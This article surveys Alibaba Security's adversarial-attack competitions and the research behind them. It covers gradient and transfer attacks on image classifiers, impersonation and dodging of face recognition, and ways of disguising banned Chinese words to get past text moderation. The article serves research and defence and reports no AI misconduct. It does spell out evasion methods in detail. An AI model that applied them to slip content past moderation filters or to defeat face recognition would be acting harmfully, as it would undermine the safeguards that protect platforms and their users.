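# Alibaba Security's adversarial-attack competitions on Tianchi, 2019 to 2022, and what came of them

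## Adversarial examples, and the contests held before Alibaba's

Between 2019 and 2022 Alibaba Security, the security department of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, ran a series of public contests on Tianchi, Alibaba Cloud's platform for data-science competitions. Teams tried to make machine-learning models fail, or to build models that could resist attack. The targets included image classifiers, face recognition and the filters that screen online content. Alibaba numbered the rounds of its Security AI Challenger Program, and the sixth ran in early 2021 with Tsinghua University in Beijing as a partner.

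### A small change to every pixel

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a person still reads it correctly. The change can be slight, and the easiest way to see how it works is with a model simple enough to calculate by hand.

Suppose a linear classifier sorts black-and-white photographs into shoes and bags. Each photograph has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "shoe" and a negative one means "bag". Half the weights are +0.001, half are −0.001, and a certain photograph of a shoe scores +40. If an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 8 levels and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 8 levels, each change lowers the total by 8 × 0.001 = 0.008. Across all 10,000 pixels the total falls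 by 80, to −40, and the classifier labels the shoe a bag. Few people would notice the difference in the photograph. Random noise of the same size is almost harmless, because if a coin toss decides whether each pixel is darkened or brightened, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.8.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can shift a linear model's score by up to εmn, where ε is the most that each input can change, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when ε stays the same. They tested this on a small model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 is large, but the digits remain legible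 because their pixels are nearly all black or white.

They also blamed the same near-linearity for the weakness of deep networks, but that claim is less well supported. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version lie in different linear regions of a deep network, and that the network bends more along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The attack Goodfellow and his co-authors derived from their theory still works on deep networks.

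### Attacks that use the model's own gradients

The limit of 8 levels in the shoe example is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Researchers score an attack by its success rate, the share of altered inputs that the target model gets wrong. Any wrong answer counts in a non-targeted attack, but a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, which is much harder.

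A white-box attacker can compute with the target's internals, including its gradients, which give for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, uses this information once and moves every pixel by the whole budget in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each:

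$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is its loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and $\Pi$ is the projection that pulls the image's changes back into that set. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step up would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

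Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the budget and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that their search might have missed rare points with higher losses.

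The same paper gave the usual defence, adversarial training, its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, the developer attacks the current model on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. Mądry and his co-authors got 89% accuracy this way against their strongest attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

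Training on altered images helps only if the alterations are adversarial. In an earlier experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues brought a network's error on FGSM images down from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such images, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. Adversarial training also needs larger networks and much more computing. Because of the computing required, practical adversarial training on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, used only the one-step attack in 2017, as Liao, Liang and colleagues noted that year in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. A model trained against one kind of change may also have little resistance to another.

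### Attacking a model from outside

A black-box attacker sees at most the target model's outputs, and sometimes not even those. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the attacker can build adversarial examples on their own models and use them against the target. This is called a transfer attack.

Attacks that take many steps are the best white-box attacks and, in their plain form, poor transfer attacks. They fit themselves to the quirks of the model at hand, much as a student who memorises one past paper does badly on the next. Three remedies recur in the contests:

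- Momentum: Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, stepped along the sign of a running sum of gradients, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x L / \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$, where $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep, so that one odd gradient does not throw the attack off course.
- Input diversity: Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resized and padded the image, half the time, before computing each gradient.
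- Translation invariance: Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, looked for a change that would also work on copies of the image shifted by a few pixels, and showed that blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel does nearly the same job for the price of one gradient.

Xie and his co-authors compared the first two on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 15. They used one network, Inception v3, to make all the adversarial images, then tested them on others. The last column gives results for a copy of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples, including some made using other models.

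| Attack built on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v3 itself | Success on Inception v4 | Success on the adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 64.6% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Many steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| Many steps, input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| Many steps, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 8.9% |
| Many steps, both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 14.3% |

The two tricks together more than quadruple transfer to an ordinary network, but they still fail six times in seven against the defended one, at least when the attacker works from a single model. Attackers therefore usually work from several models and average the models' raw scores before taking the gradient. They expect an image that fools all of these models to be more likely to fool an unfamiliar one.

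### Google Brain's contest of 2017

Researchers who proposed a defence against adversarial examples also chose the attacks they tested it against, and a new attack could defeat the defence within months. In 2017 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, responded with a contest at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, in which independent teams supplied both the attacks and the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

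The contest had separate tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs through Kaggle, a competition site, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret photographs. Programs had 500 seconds to process each batch of 100 photographs. For each batch, the organisers drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255, and they cut back any image that exceeded it. A defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly, and a non-targeted attack earned a point for each image a defence mislabelled. A targeted attack earned a point only if the defence gave the chosen label. Each program's score was its share of the possible points. Attackers could not query the defences while building their images, so every attack was a transfer attack.

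The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A Tsinghua team came first in all three tracks, entering as TSAIL, the name of a research group at the university.

| Track | TSAIL's score | Best baseline supplied by the organisers | TSAIL's score against its worst opponent | Best such worst-case score by any team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 78.2% | 34.6% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
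| Targeted attack | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defence | 95.3% | 77.3% | 11.8% | 53.6% |

The two right-hand columns, which Kurakin and colleagues calculated afterwards, did not affect the ranking. They make the winning defence look much less impressive, because it labelled 95.3% of images correctly on average but only 11.8% against one of the attacks. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. Averaging over the submitted attacks lets a defence score well by beating the many weak ones, but a real attacker needs only one that works.

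TSAIL's attack ran the momentum method for ten steps on eight networks at once, four of them adversarially trained. The team's defence was a denoiser, a second network that cleans the image before the classifier receives it. Liao and colleagues found that training the denoiser to match the original image pixel by pixel did little good against attacks built on the classifier itself. At a budget of 16, accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without. What remained of the attack after cleaning grew from layer to layer until it changed the classifier's answer. So they instead trained the denoiser to make the classifier's late-stage outputs match those for the original image.

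The rules suited such a defence. Kurakin and his co-authors pointed out that cleaning the input tends to fail against an attacker who knows about the cleaner and computes gradients through it, but no attacker in the contest could do that. The advantage did not last, even against attackers without that access. Xie, whose team had come second in the defence track by randomly resizing and padding the input image, used the same operations in the input-diversity attack. Combined with momentum and several source models, it averaged 73.0% success against the contest's top defences and official baselines, 6.6 percentage points more than the winning attack. The translation-invariant attack then averaged 82% against eight defences, including the denoiser. Three of that attack's four authors had been on the team that built the denoiser.

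Google's contest banned queries, although many real attackers can try an input and see what happens. A later contest, the Adversarial Vision Challenge, let attackers query individual models and adapt their attacks to them.

### Alibaba Security and its partner

The 2017 results help explain why Alibaba later worked with Tsinghua. Alibaba Security and the university jointly invited challengers to test models of text, images, video and audio in the sixth round, according to its rules page, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* (2021). By then the Tsinghua group had worked on adversarial examples for years. *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), the doctoral thesis of a member of the 2017 team, brings together the momentum and translation-invariant attacks, a black-box attack on face recognition and a benchmark for comparing defences. Tianyu Pang, another member, advertised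 the sixth round in the slides for *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a survey of the group's defences. Yuan He, one of the organisers of Alibaba's first contest, also had a personal tie to Tsinghua, where he took both his degrees.

He is listed as an organiser in the proposal that Alibaba (2019) wrote for that contest, which was held with IJCAI, an international AI conference. He was a staff engineer working on an AI system for content moderation, and had earlier managed research on document analysis at Fujitsu. Hui Xue, a director of algorithms and data science, led a team of more than 50 engineers and scientists who built AI for the security department. Xue had more than eight years' experience in computer vision, language processing and fraud risk. The third organiser, Yiting Wang, ran Tianchi. According to the proposal, the platform had drawn 250,000 players from 93 countries and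 regions and hosted more than 100 competitions since 2014, including one with IJCAI in each year from 2015 to 2018.

A shopping company needs filters that resist evasion because sellers supply the pictures and descriptions, and software has to do most of the screening for banned goods, fraud and spam. A seller whose listing gets blocked has a reason to alter the picture and try again, and controls every pixel of the file. Kurakin and his co-authors gave a very similar example of a digital attack, in which someone posts spam as an image and perturbs the file so that the detector misses it. In the terms above, the seller is a black-box attacker with queries, who learns from each upload whether it got through. A filter's accuracy on honest uploads is a poor predictor of its accuracy against such a seller.

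The proposal itself calls AI systems a "lucrative target to attackers" and mentions e-commerce among their uses, but it cites no attack on Alibaba's own filters. The link to moderation is therefore inferred from Alibaba's business and He's job. Alibaba also used adversarial perturbations itself. According to Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI*, a republished summary of a company article, Alibaba Security's Turing Lab added them to captchas, the picture puzzles that separate people from bots, so that customers could still solve the puzzles but automated solvers mostly could not.

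For its own contest Alibaba kept Google's three tasks (non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defence) and replaced the general photographs with pictures of products for sale.

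## 2019: product photos, face recognition and ImageNet

Alibaba promised in its proposal to release 110,000 product photos in 110 categories, and claimed that no earlier contest had used images from online shopping. The tentative schedule ran from 15 February to 31 May. It gives the year as 2018, which must be a mistake because the contest was part of the 2019 conference. More than 1,000 teams registered, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer, and the winners were to present their work at a workshop on AI for business security in Macau. IJCAI (2019) set aside the afternoon of 15 August for the challenge.

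*Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (Zhang, Jung and Liang, 2019) puts the training set at about 11,000 photographs. This is more likely a dropped zero than a sign that teams received fewer photographs than Alibaba planned. The three researchers, from Xidian University in China, came fifth in the defence track, so they had handled the data. But they also checked their models on 5,000 unaltered photographs, which would be nearly half of a set that small.

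### A price on every change

Google's organisers had given each batch of images a budget, and an attacker lost nothing by using all of it. Alibaba's organisers charged for the size of the change. Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, set out the rule for one image and one evaluation model:

$$D = \begin{cases} 64 & \text{if the attack fails} \\ \dfrac{1}{299^2}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{299}\sum_{j=1}^{299} \lVert x'_{ij} - x_{ij} \rVert_2 & \text{if it succeeds} \end{cases}$$

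Here $x_{ij}$ and $x'_{ij}$ are the red, green and blue values of the same pixel in the original and altered images, and the double bars denote the Euclidean length of the difference between them. A team's score was the average of $D$ over all 550 test images and all evaluation models, and the lowest score won.

If an attack raises all three colour values of every pixel by 8 levels, each pixel moves by √(8² + 8² + 8²), or about 13.9. The image then gets 13.9 penalty points for every model it fools. The 64-point penalty for a failure equals a change of about 37 levels to every colour value, which anyone would notice. Attackers therefore had to balance fooling more models against keeping the change small. With three evaluation models, an image that fools two of them at a distance of 10 scores (10 + 10 + 64)/3 = 28. A larger change that fools all three improves the score only if its distance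 is below 28.

The rule also suited changes confined to a few places. Ordinary Euclidean distance squares each change before adding, so changing one pixel by 16 counts for more than changing two pixels by 8 each (16 against 11.3). Alibaba's rule added the pixel distances without squaring them, so the two counted the same. An attacker could therefore confine the change to the part of the photograph that most affected the classifiers.

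In the defence track, the organisers used nearly the same quantity in reverse. A defence scored zero for an image it mislabelled. For an image it labelled correctly, it scored the average pixel distance between the altered image and the original, so withstanding larger changes earned more points. The organisers averaged these scores over all the images and attacks, none of which had access to the defence's internals. A correct label on an unaltered photograph would score zero, because the distance is zero. Most images a shopping site screens are honest uploads, so a defence could do well in the contest and still be a poor filter.

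### The winning targeted attack

Wu and his co-authors, at Purdue University, won the targeted track. They had 25 minutes for the 550 final images, or less than three seconds each. Part of the task was in effect a white-box attack, because Alibaba had given the teams three models and they knew that two of these were also used for evaluation.

Anyone who attacks several models at once must decide how much weight to give each. In the 2017 contest Dong and colleagues had fixed the weights in advance. For targeted attacks with a budget below 8, for example, they gave one-third of the weight to Inception v3 and two-thirds to an adversarially trained network. Wu and colleagues recalculated the weights at every step, and the step size too. Their program handles each image as follows:

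1. It averages the models' raw scores, with equal weights at first, and computes the gradient that raises the probability of the target label.
2. It sets the step size from the probability that the models already give the target label. At a probability of zero it takes the largest step allowed. The step shrinks in proportion as the probability rises, and reaches its minimum at 0.5.
3. It moves the image by one step and tests the result on each model.
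4. If every model gives the target label, it stops. Otherwise it sets the weight of each model that it has already fooled to zero, shares the weight equally among the others, and returns to the first step.

In symbols, the step size is

$$\eta = \eta_{\max} - (\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\,\frac{\min(p,\,0.5)}{0.5}$$

where $p$ is the weighted average probability of the target label. With a largest step of 100 and a smallest of 1, a probability of 0.25 gives a step of 50.5. The program covers ground quickly while the image is far from its goal, then slows down so as not to overshoot and add change that the team would have to pay for. Wu and colleagues adapted this from a method that Rony and co-authors had devised for the 2018 NeurIPS contest, which ties the size of the change to the label the model currently gives.

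With fixed weights, an attack can also stall when an image fools the first model but not the second, because part of every step still goes towards fooling the first. The program therefore drops the first model so that the whole step goes towards fooling the second. If a later step undoes the success against the first model, the program restores that model's weight.

Wu and colleagues ran this procedure in stages. They first attacked Inception v3, which they had trained themselves, and used the result as a starting image. They then attacked two publicly available networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with small steps, using a mask to keep the change away from a 30-pixel border. If 40 steps did not fool both networks, they went back to the starting image and allowed larger steps over the whole picture, then larger steps still. This saved time and kept the changes small, except on images that were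 hard to attack.

Rounding and resizing also affected the results. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so the program has to round. Ordinary rounding turns a rise of 5.9 levels into 6, but the team cut it to 5, always rounding towards the original, which worked best of the three methods they tried. The evaluation models take images of different sizes, and the organisers' example code resized images with a standard Python library. The resizing function in the team's version of TensorFlow, which they used to run the models, behaved slightly differently, so an image that seemed to succeed on their own machine could fail in the contest. They therefore rounded and resized every trial image as the scoring software would before counting it as a success.

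The team published the scores it got as it improved the program:

| Version of the attack | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD on two models, in PyTorch | 41.64 |
| The same in TensorFlow | 41.00 |
| Changing weights and step size | 39.82 |
| Rounding, masks and other tricks added | 38.62 |
| Third model added | 34.98 |

The changing weights and step size, which the paper presents as its main idea, account for 1.18 points of the total gain of 6.66. The third model, the one the team had trained itself, accounts for 3.64, more than half. The improvements were added one after another, so a different order might have divided the gain differently. Still, the third model's large effect suggests that the team had no access to at least one evaluation model, and that the attack had to transfer to it.

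Wu and colleagues do not give a success rate, but their average score of 34.98 implies that the attack succeeded on at least 45% of the pairs of image and model, since each success lowers a pair's score by at most 64 points. If the successful changes had an average size of 10, the rate would be about 54%. The same code came only 23rd in the non-targeted track, where the team found that noise scattered in a grid of 7-by-7 patches worked better than noise in a single region.

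### A filter for fine detail

Zhang and colleagues defended their classifier by removing part of every image before classifying it. They used the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of brightness. Slow waves carry broad shapes and shading, and fast waves carry edges, texture and noise. Their filter transforms the image, deletes the fast waves and transforms the rest back into a picture:

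$$x \leftarrow \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask $M$ is 1 for waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both at most $r$, and 0 otherwise. A smaller $r$ removes more detail.

The filter helps because photographs and adversarial changes spread their energy differently across frequencies. Zhang and colleagues measured this energy, the squared strength of the waves, in 5,000 contest photographs and found most of it in the low frequencies. They then made adversarial changes to the photographs with PGD and found that the energy of those changes was spread almost evenly. A filter that keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction keeps about a quarter of all the waves, and so about a quarter of the energy of the attacker's change. This halves the change's overall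 size, while the photograph loses little. The small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave a similar result.

Gradients can pass through the filter, so the team could run adversarial training with the filter already in place. They used a variant called TRADES:

$$\min_{w}\left\{ L(f_w(x), y) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon} L\left(f_w(x), f_w(x+\delta)\right) \right\}$$

In this formula, $f_w(x)$ is the output of a network with weights $w$ for image $x$. The first term trains the network to label the original image correctly. The second term trains it to keep its output stable by comparing its outputs on the altered and original images. The version by Mądry and his co-authors instead compares the output on the altered image with the true label. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy in TRADES.

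All the team's models were copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The scores show what each part contributed:

| Defence | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.04 |
| Adversarial training only | 9.99 |
| Filter only | 14.97 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 19.05 |
| Several such models with different values of $r$ | 19.75 |
| Winning entry in the track | 20.13 |

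The filter alone beat adversarial training alone, which is surprising because adversarial training was the standard defence. The contest rules help explain this result because, as in Google's contest, attackers could not compute gradients through a defence. An attacker who could do so would have been able to put the change into the low frequencies that the filter keeps. Zhang and colleagues report no test against such an attacker. They did find that accuracy on unaltered photographs fell as the filter removed more detail, a loss that the scoring rule did not directly penalise.

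Clean-up of this kind is still a weak defence for product pictures. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested JPEG compression and blurring, which also remove mainly fine detail. After either treatment, altered product images still misled web agents (programs that browse and shop for a user) more than 75% of the time. Strong random noise cut the rate to 45.7%, but it also lowered the agents' accuracy on unaltered images to 58.5%.

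The winning defence seems to have come from Yu Nenghai and Zhang Weiming's group at the University of Science and Technology of China. *全球最大规模Deepfake 检测挑战赛揭榜*, an article on the Chinese AI site Zhuanzhi about the group's second place in a later Facebook deepfake-detection contest, mentions the earlier win in passing but does not describe the defence.

### The Security AI Challenger Program

Alibaba Security followed the IJCAI contest with the Security AI Challenger Program. The series probably began later in 2019, but no reliable source gives the launch date, the original partners or the initial prizes. Submissions for the sixth round opened in January 2021, so if the series began after the conference in August 2019, Alibaba ran the first five rounds within about 17 months.

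According to Alibaba's rules page for the sixth round, the organisers changed the models each round to imitate different situations. A team could not count on an attack tuned to one round's models working in the next. The page mentions a total prize pool of 2 million yuan, apparently for the whole series, since it lists the sixth round's prize money separately in dollars. It does not show whether Tsinghua was involved from the beginning.

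The first round is believed to have been about face recognition, but no reliable source confirms this or gives the round's data, limits or winners. It would have been a natural choice, since Alibaba Cloud Developer's article about the IJCAI contest listed face recognition first among the applications of adversarial examples. The article noted that a small change can hide a face from a system or make the system report a wrong identity chosen by the attacker. The methods for doing this are easier to establish than the details of Alibaba's round, because researchers have written up similar contests elsewhere.

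### Moving a face across the threshold

The product classifiers assigned each photograph one of 110 fixed labels. A face recogniser cannot use a fixed list because its developers do not know in advance whom it will have to recognise. Instead, a network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a position in space. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The system judges that two photographs show the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold.

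In June 2018 the Machines Can See conference (MCS) in Moscow held a contest on attacking such a system. The recogniser took a colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels and returned 512 numbers, according to *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019), which the winning team wrote. The numbers formed a vector of length one, so each face was a direction in a space of 512 dimensions. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

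$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, which gives a distance of about 1.41. With a threshold of 1.0, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, the system would accept two photographs as the same person if the distance between them was less than 1.0.

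An attacker who wants to pass as someone else starts from a photograph of one person and a target photograph of another. PGD needs little adjustment for this. In place of the loss for a wrong label, the attacker uses the distance to the target's embedding and steps downhill:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \lVert f(x^{t}) - f(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert^2\right)\right)$$

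Here $f$ is the network that produces the embedding. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the change to each pixel within the budget, so the photograph still looks like the first person to a human while its embedding moves towards the second person's. This attack, called impersonation, succeeds once the distance between the two embeddings falls below the threshold. In the opposite attack, dodging, someone enrolled in the system tries to avoid recognition. The attacker changes the minus sign to a plus and moves the embedding away from the one for their stored photograph until the distance exceeds the threshold.

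An operator who lowers the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 makes impersonation harder, because the attacker must get within about 53 degrees of the target instead of 60. The lower threshold also makes dodging easier, because the attacker has less distance to cover, and it rejects more genuine users whose photographs are poor.

Competitors in the Moscow contest had to impersonate a target without access to the recogniser's gradients. One option was a transfer attack, and *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (2018) tried the combination of momentum and input diversity on the task. Another was to use the recogniser's output. It returned all 512 numbers of the embedding for every picture, which gave an attacker much more information about a failed attempt than a yes-or-no answer would. An attacker could change a photograph slightly, check whether its embedding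 had moved nearer to the target's, and keep the changes that helped.

The winning team, GRIP, brought the average distance down to 0.928, an angle of about 55 degrees. That is below a threshold of 1.0, but the team warned that 1.0 does not always identify faces reliably. Many of its altered photographs would probably have failed at the stricter threshold a careful operator would choose. The team later improved the method considerably and tested it against others on a replica of the contest's system. Even at a threshold of 1.0, one rival attack failed most of the time and another succeeded in only 64% of cases, so black-box impersonation was possible in 2018 but far from routine.

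### Attacks on face recognition after 2019

Two years after Moscow, *RobFR* (2020) compared a wide range of recognisers, defences and attacks, with and without access to the model's internals. It concluded that the commercial face-recognition services it tried were still not acceptably robust. It also introduced landmark-guided cutout, an attack designed to transfer between recognisers, which uses the positions of facial features to choose patches of the image to blank out. This stops the attack from relying on any one feature that another recogniser might ignore.

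Some attacks on face recognition use no gradients. In 2022 Cujo AI and Adversa AI set up a black-box recogniser protected against adversarial attacks and invited entrants to impersonate other people. *Face Pasting Attack* (Bunzel, 2022) describes the third-place entry, which pasted the target's face into the source photograph and varied its position, size, rotation and transparency. Its best score took about 200 queries per attack, but a successful impersonation took only about 7.7, so a limit on the number of attempts helps only if it is very low. A person might well notice a pasted face, so such an image is not always an adversarial example in the strict sense, but it still defeats a system that no human monitors.

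*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2025) addresses a practical obstacle for outside attackers, who need several different models to attack at once. Its method saves copies of a face recogniser at intermediate points in its training, so one training process yields several models. During the attack, it also adjusts the copies' internal outputs to make the copies harder to fool, and the resulting faces transfer better to other models.

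Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, including Bunzel, report a contest with one track for detecting attacks and another for resisting them in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (2025). Specialists were still organising such contests, which suggests that face recognition has no settled defence. However, the danger depends a good deal on how a system gets its pictures. All the attacks above assume that the attacker can submit an image file. If the system's own camera takes the photograph, the attacker has to alter something in front of the lens, which is considerably harder than changing the pixels directly.

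### The ImageNet contest

The second round of Alibaba's series is believed to have been an attack on ImageNet classifiers, and some first-hand evidence of it survives. In *Attack-ImageNet*, two competitors with the GitHub names Equation and LayneH published the code that came third in what they call the Tianchi ImageNet Adversarial Attack Challenge. Their notes give no date or round number but cite a paper from November 2019, so they were written no earlier than that.

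Because the target was a defended model, the third-placed team, Equation and LayneH, built its attack on adversarially trained networks and averaged their raw scores. Attacks built on ordinary networks transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones. By then Facebook had released ImageNet networks from a project that Xie led, which were trained against attacks stronger than the one-step kind and contain layers that remove noise from their intermediate outputs. The team used ready-made networks from this release and from the published code of another attack, and trained nothing from scratch.

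They attacked these networks with PGD, starting with large steps and shrinking them as the attack went on. They also balanced two aims, pushing the image away from its correct label and pulling it towards a particular wrong one. The usual way to write such a combination is

$$J(x') = L(x', y) - \lambda\, L(x', y_{\text{target}})$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $y_{\text{target}}$ is the chosen wrong one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The attacker raises $J$. The first term alone may do no more than turn one breed of dog into a similar breed, and an image that has barely crossed the border between two breeds on one network may still be on the right side of it on another. The second term gives the change a definite destination. It is also harder to satisfy, which is a reason to keep both. Equation and LayneH do not say how they set the balance or chose the wrong labels.

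Their last trick was to compute the loss on copies of the image at several sizes and on its mirror image, then combine the results. Like input diversity, this makes the change work on slightly different versions of the image, so it depends less on the exact position of each pixel. Using several copies at every step takes more computing than using one random copy, but gives a steadier gradient. With three sizes and two orientations, for example, each step needs six passes through every network. The notes don't include scores for the separate parts, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

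The second-placed team reportedly used a modified version of the combined momentum and input-diversity attack, though no reliable source gives the details.

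## 2020: text filters, object detectors and forged images

After the ImageNet contest, Alibaba Security moved from images to text. In the third round of its Security AI Challenger Program, teams attacked a text classifier. The GitHub repository *TextualAdversarialAttack-Tianchi*, by the competitor sfzhou5678, contains code for an entry that ranked 12th of 1,175 and won a prize for inventiveness. *单词级文本对抗攻击* (程, 2023), a Beijing Institute of Technology slide deck on word-level attacks, cites the round as an example of how people get abusive words past a social network's filter.

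The round probably ran in the first half of 2020, since it fell between the ImageNet contest and an object-detection contest whose workshop met that October. Its partners, scoring rule and winning methods are unconfirmed. Alibaba staff published research on the same problem that year, which shows what attacking or defending such a filter involved.

### Preserving the meaning

An attacker can raise a pixel in a photograph from 100 to 101 without anyone noticing. Changing text means replacing whole characters, such as 赌, the first character of the word for gambling, and any reader can see the change. But as 程 points out, readers can usually guess what the original said. An attack on text can therefore be visible and still work, as long as readers get the same meaning from it and the classifier gives the wrong label.

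There are many ways to do this in written Chinese. Li, Du and colleagues (2020) sorted the tricks into six kinds in *TextShield*, a paper from Zhejiang University and Alibaba at the USENIX Security Symposium. More than 98% of the real examples they collected fitted one of the six.

| Change | Example | Meaning of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a meaningless character | 没有 → 没t有 | there is no |
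| Spell the word in pinyin, the standard romanisation | 智障 → zhi zhang | idiot |
| Split characters into their components | 炸弹 → 火乍弓单 | bomb |
| Use the traditional form of a character | 裸体 → 裸體 | nude |
| Use look-alike characters | 赌博 → 堵搏 | gambling |
| Use a character with the same sound | 色情 → 涩情 | pornography |

Attackers can also combine the tricks, for example by misspelling the pinyin. In abusive and pornographic posts from Chinese social media, users mostly inserted characters or switched to pinyin. They seldom used traditional characters, probably because online services can easily convert them to simplified ones before classifying the text.

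Without a pixel budget, a researcher needs another way to check that an attack has preserved the message. Counting changed characters isn't enough. Li and colleagues used two such counts. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The Jaccard coefficient compares the sets of characters, $A$ and $B$, in the two texts:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

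洁身自好远离赌博 is an eight-character warning to keep out of trouble and away from gambling. If an attacker replaces 赌博 ("gambling") with the look-alike 堵搏, two characters change, so the edit distance is 2. The two versions share six of their ten distinct characters, so the Jaccard coefficient is 0.6. Replacing 远离 ("keep away from") with 参与 ("take part in") gives the same two scores but turns the warning into a recommendation to gamble.

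Li and colleagues therefore also measured semantic similarity with SimNet, a Baidu model that compares the meanings of Chinese texts. Their attack could change at most four words and had to keep the similarity at 0.75 or higher. Successful attacks on undefended classifiers had average similarity scores between 0.86 and 0.91. Real users' disguised posts scored about 0.87 against hand-restored versions, so by this measure the automated attacks altered the meaning no more than people do. However, SimNet is itself a neural network, so a disguise that misleads a classifier might mislead it too. It is unconfirmed whether the third round scored its entries in a similar way.

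### Finding the words to change

An attacker who tried every combination would have little hope. A post of 40 characters contains about 20 two-character words. Li and colleagues list 15 variants of their six tricks, so changing any four words could produce up to 4,845 × 15⁴ versions, or about 245 million. They needed only about 66 queries for each successful attack on an ordinary classifier of abusive posts, because they adapted TextBugger, an existing attack on English text:

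1. The program queries the classifier to measure how strongly its confidence depends on each word.
2. It takes the most important word, tries the disguises on it and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most.
3. It moves on to the next word until the label changes or it reaches the limit of four words.

The attack succeeded on 86.0% of abusive posts and changed an average of 2.19 words in each. It is a black-box attack, but the attacker has a fair amount of information because the classifier returns its confidence with every verdict.

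### TextShield

Spelling correction, the standard remedy in English, works poorly against such disguises in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, and often only the surrounding word shows that a character is wrong. Li and colleagues tried two Chinese correctors on disguised abusive posts, and neither raised a classifier's accuracy by more than about three percentage points. They also doubted that adversarial training would help much, because Chinese has more than 50,000 characters and users can disguise each in several ways. A model trained on some disguises would probably fail on others.

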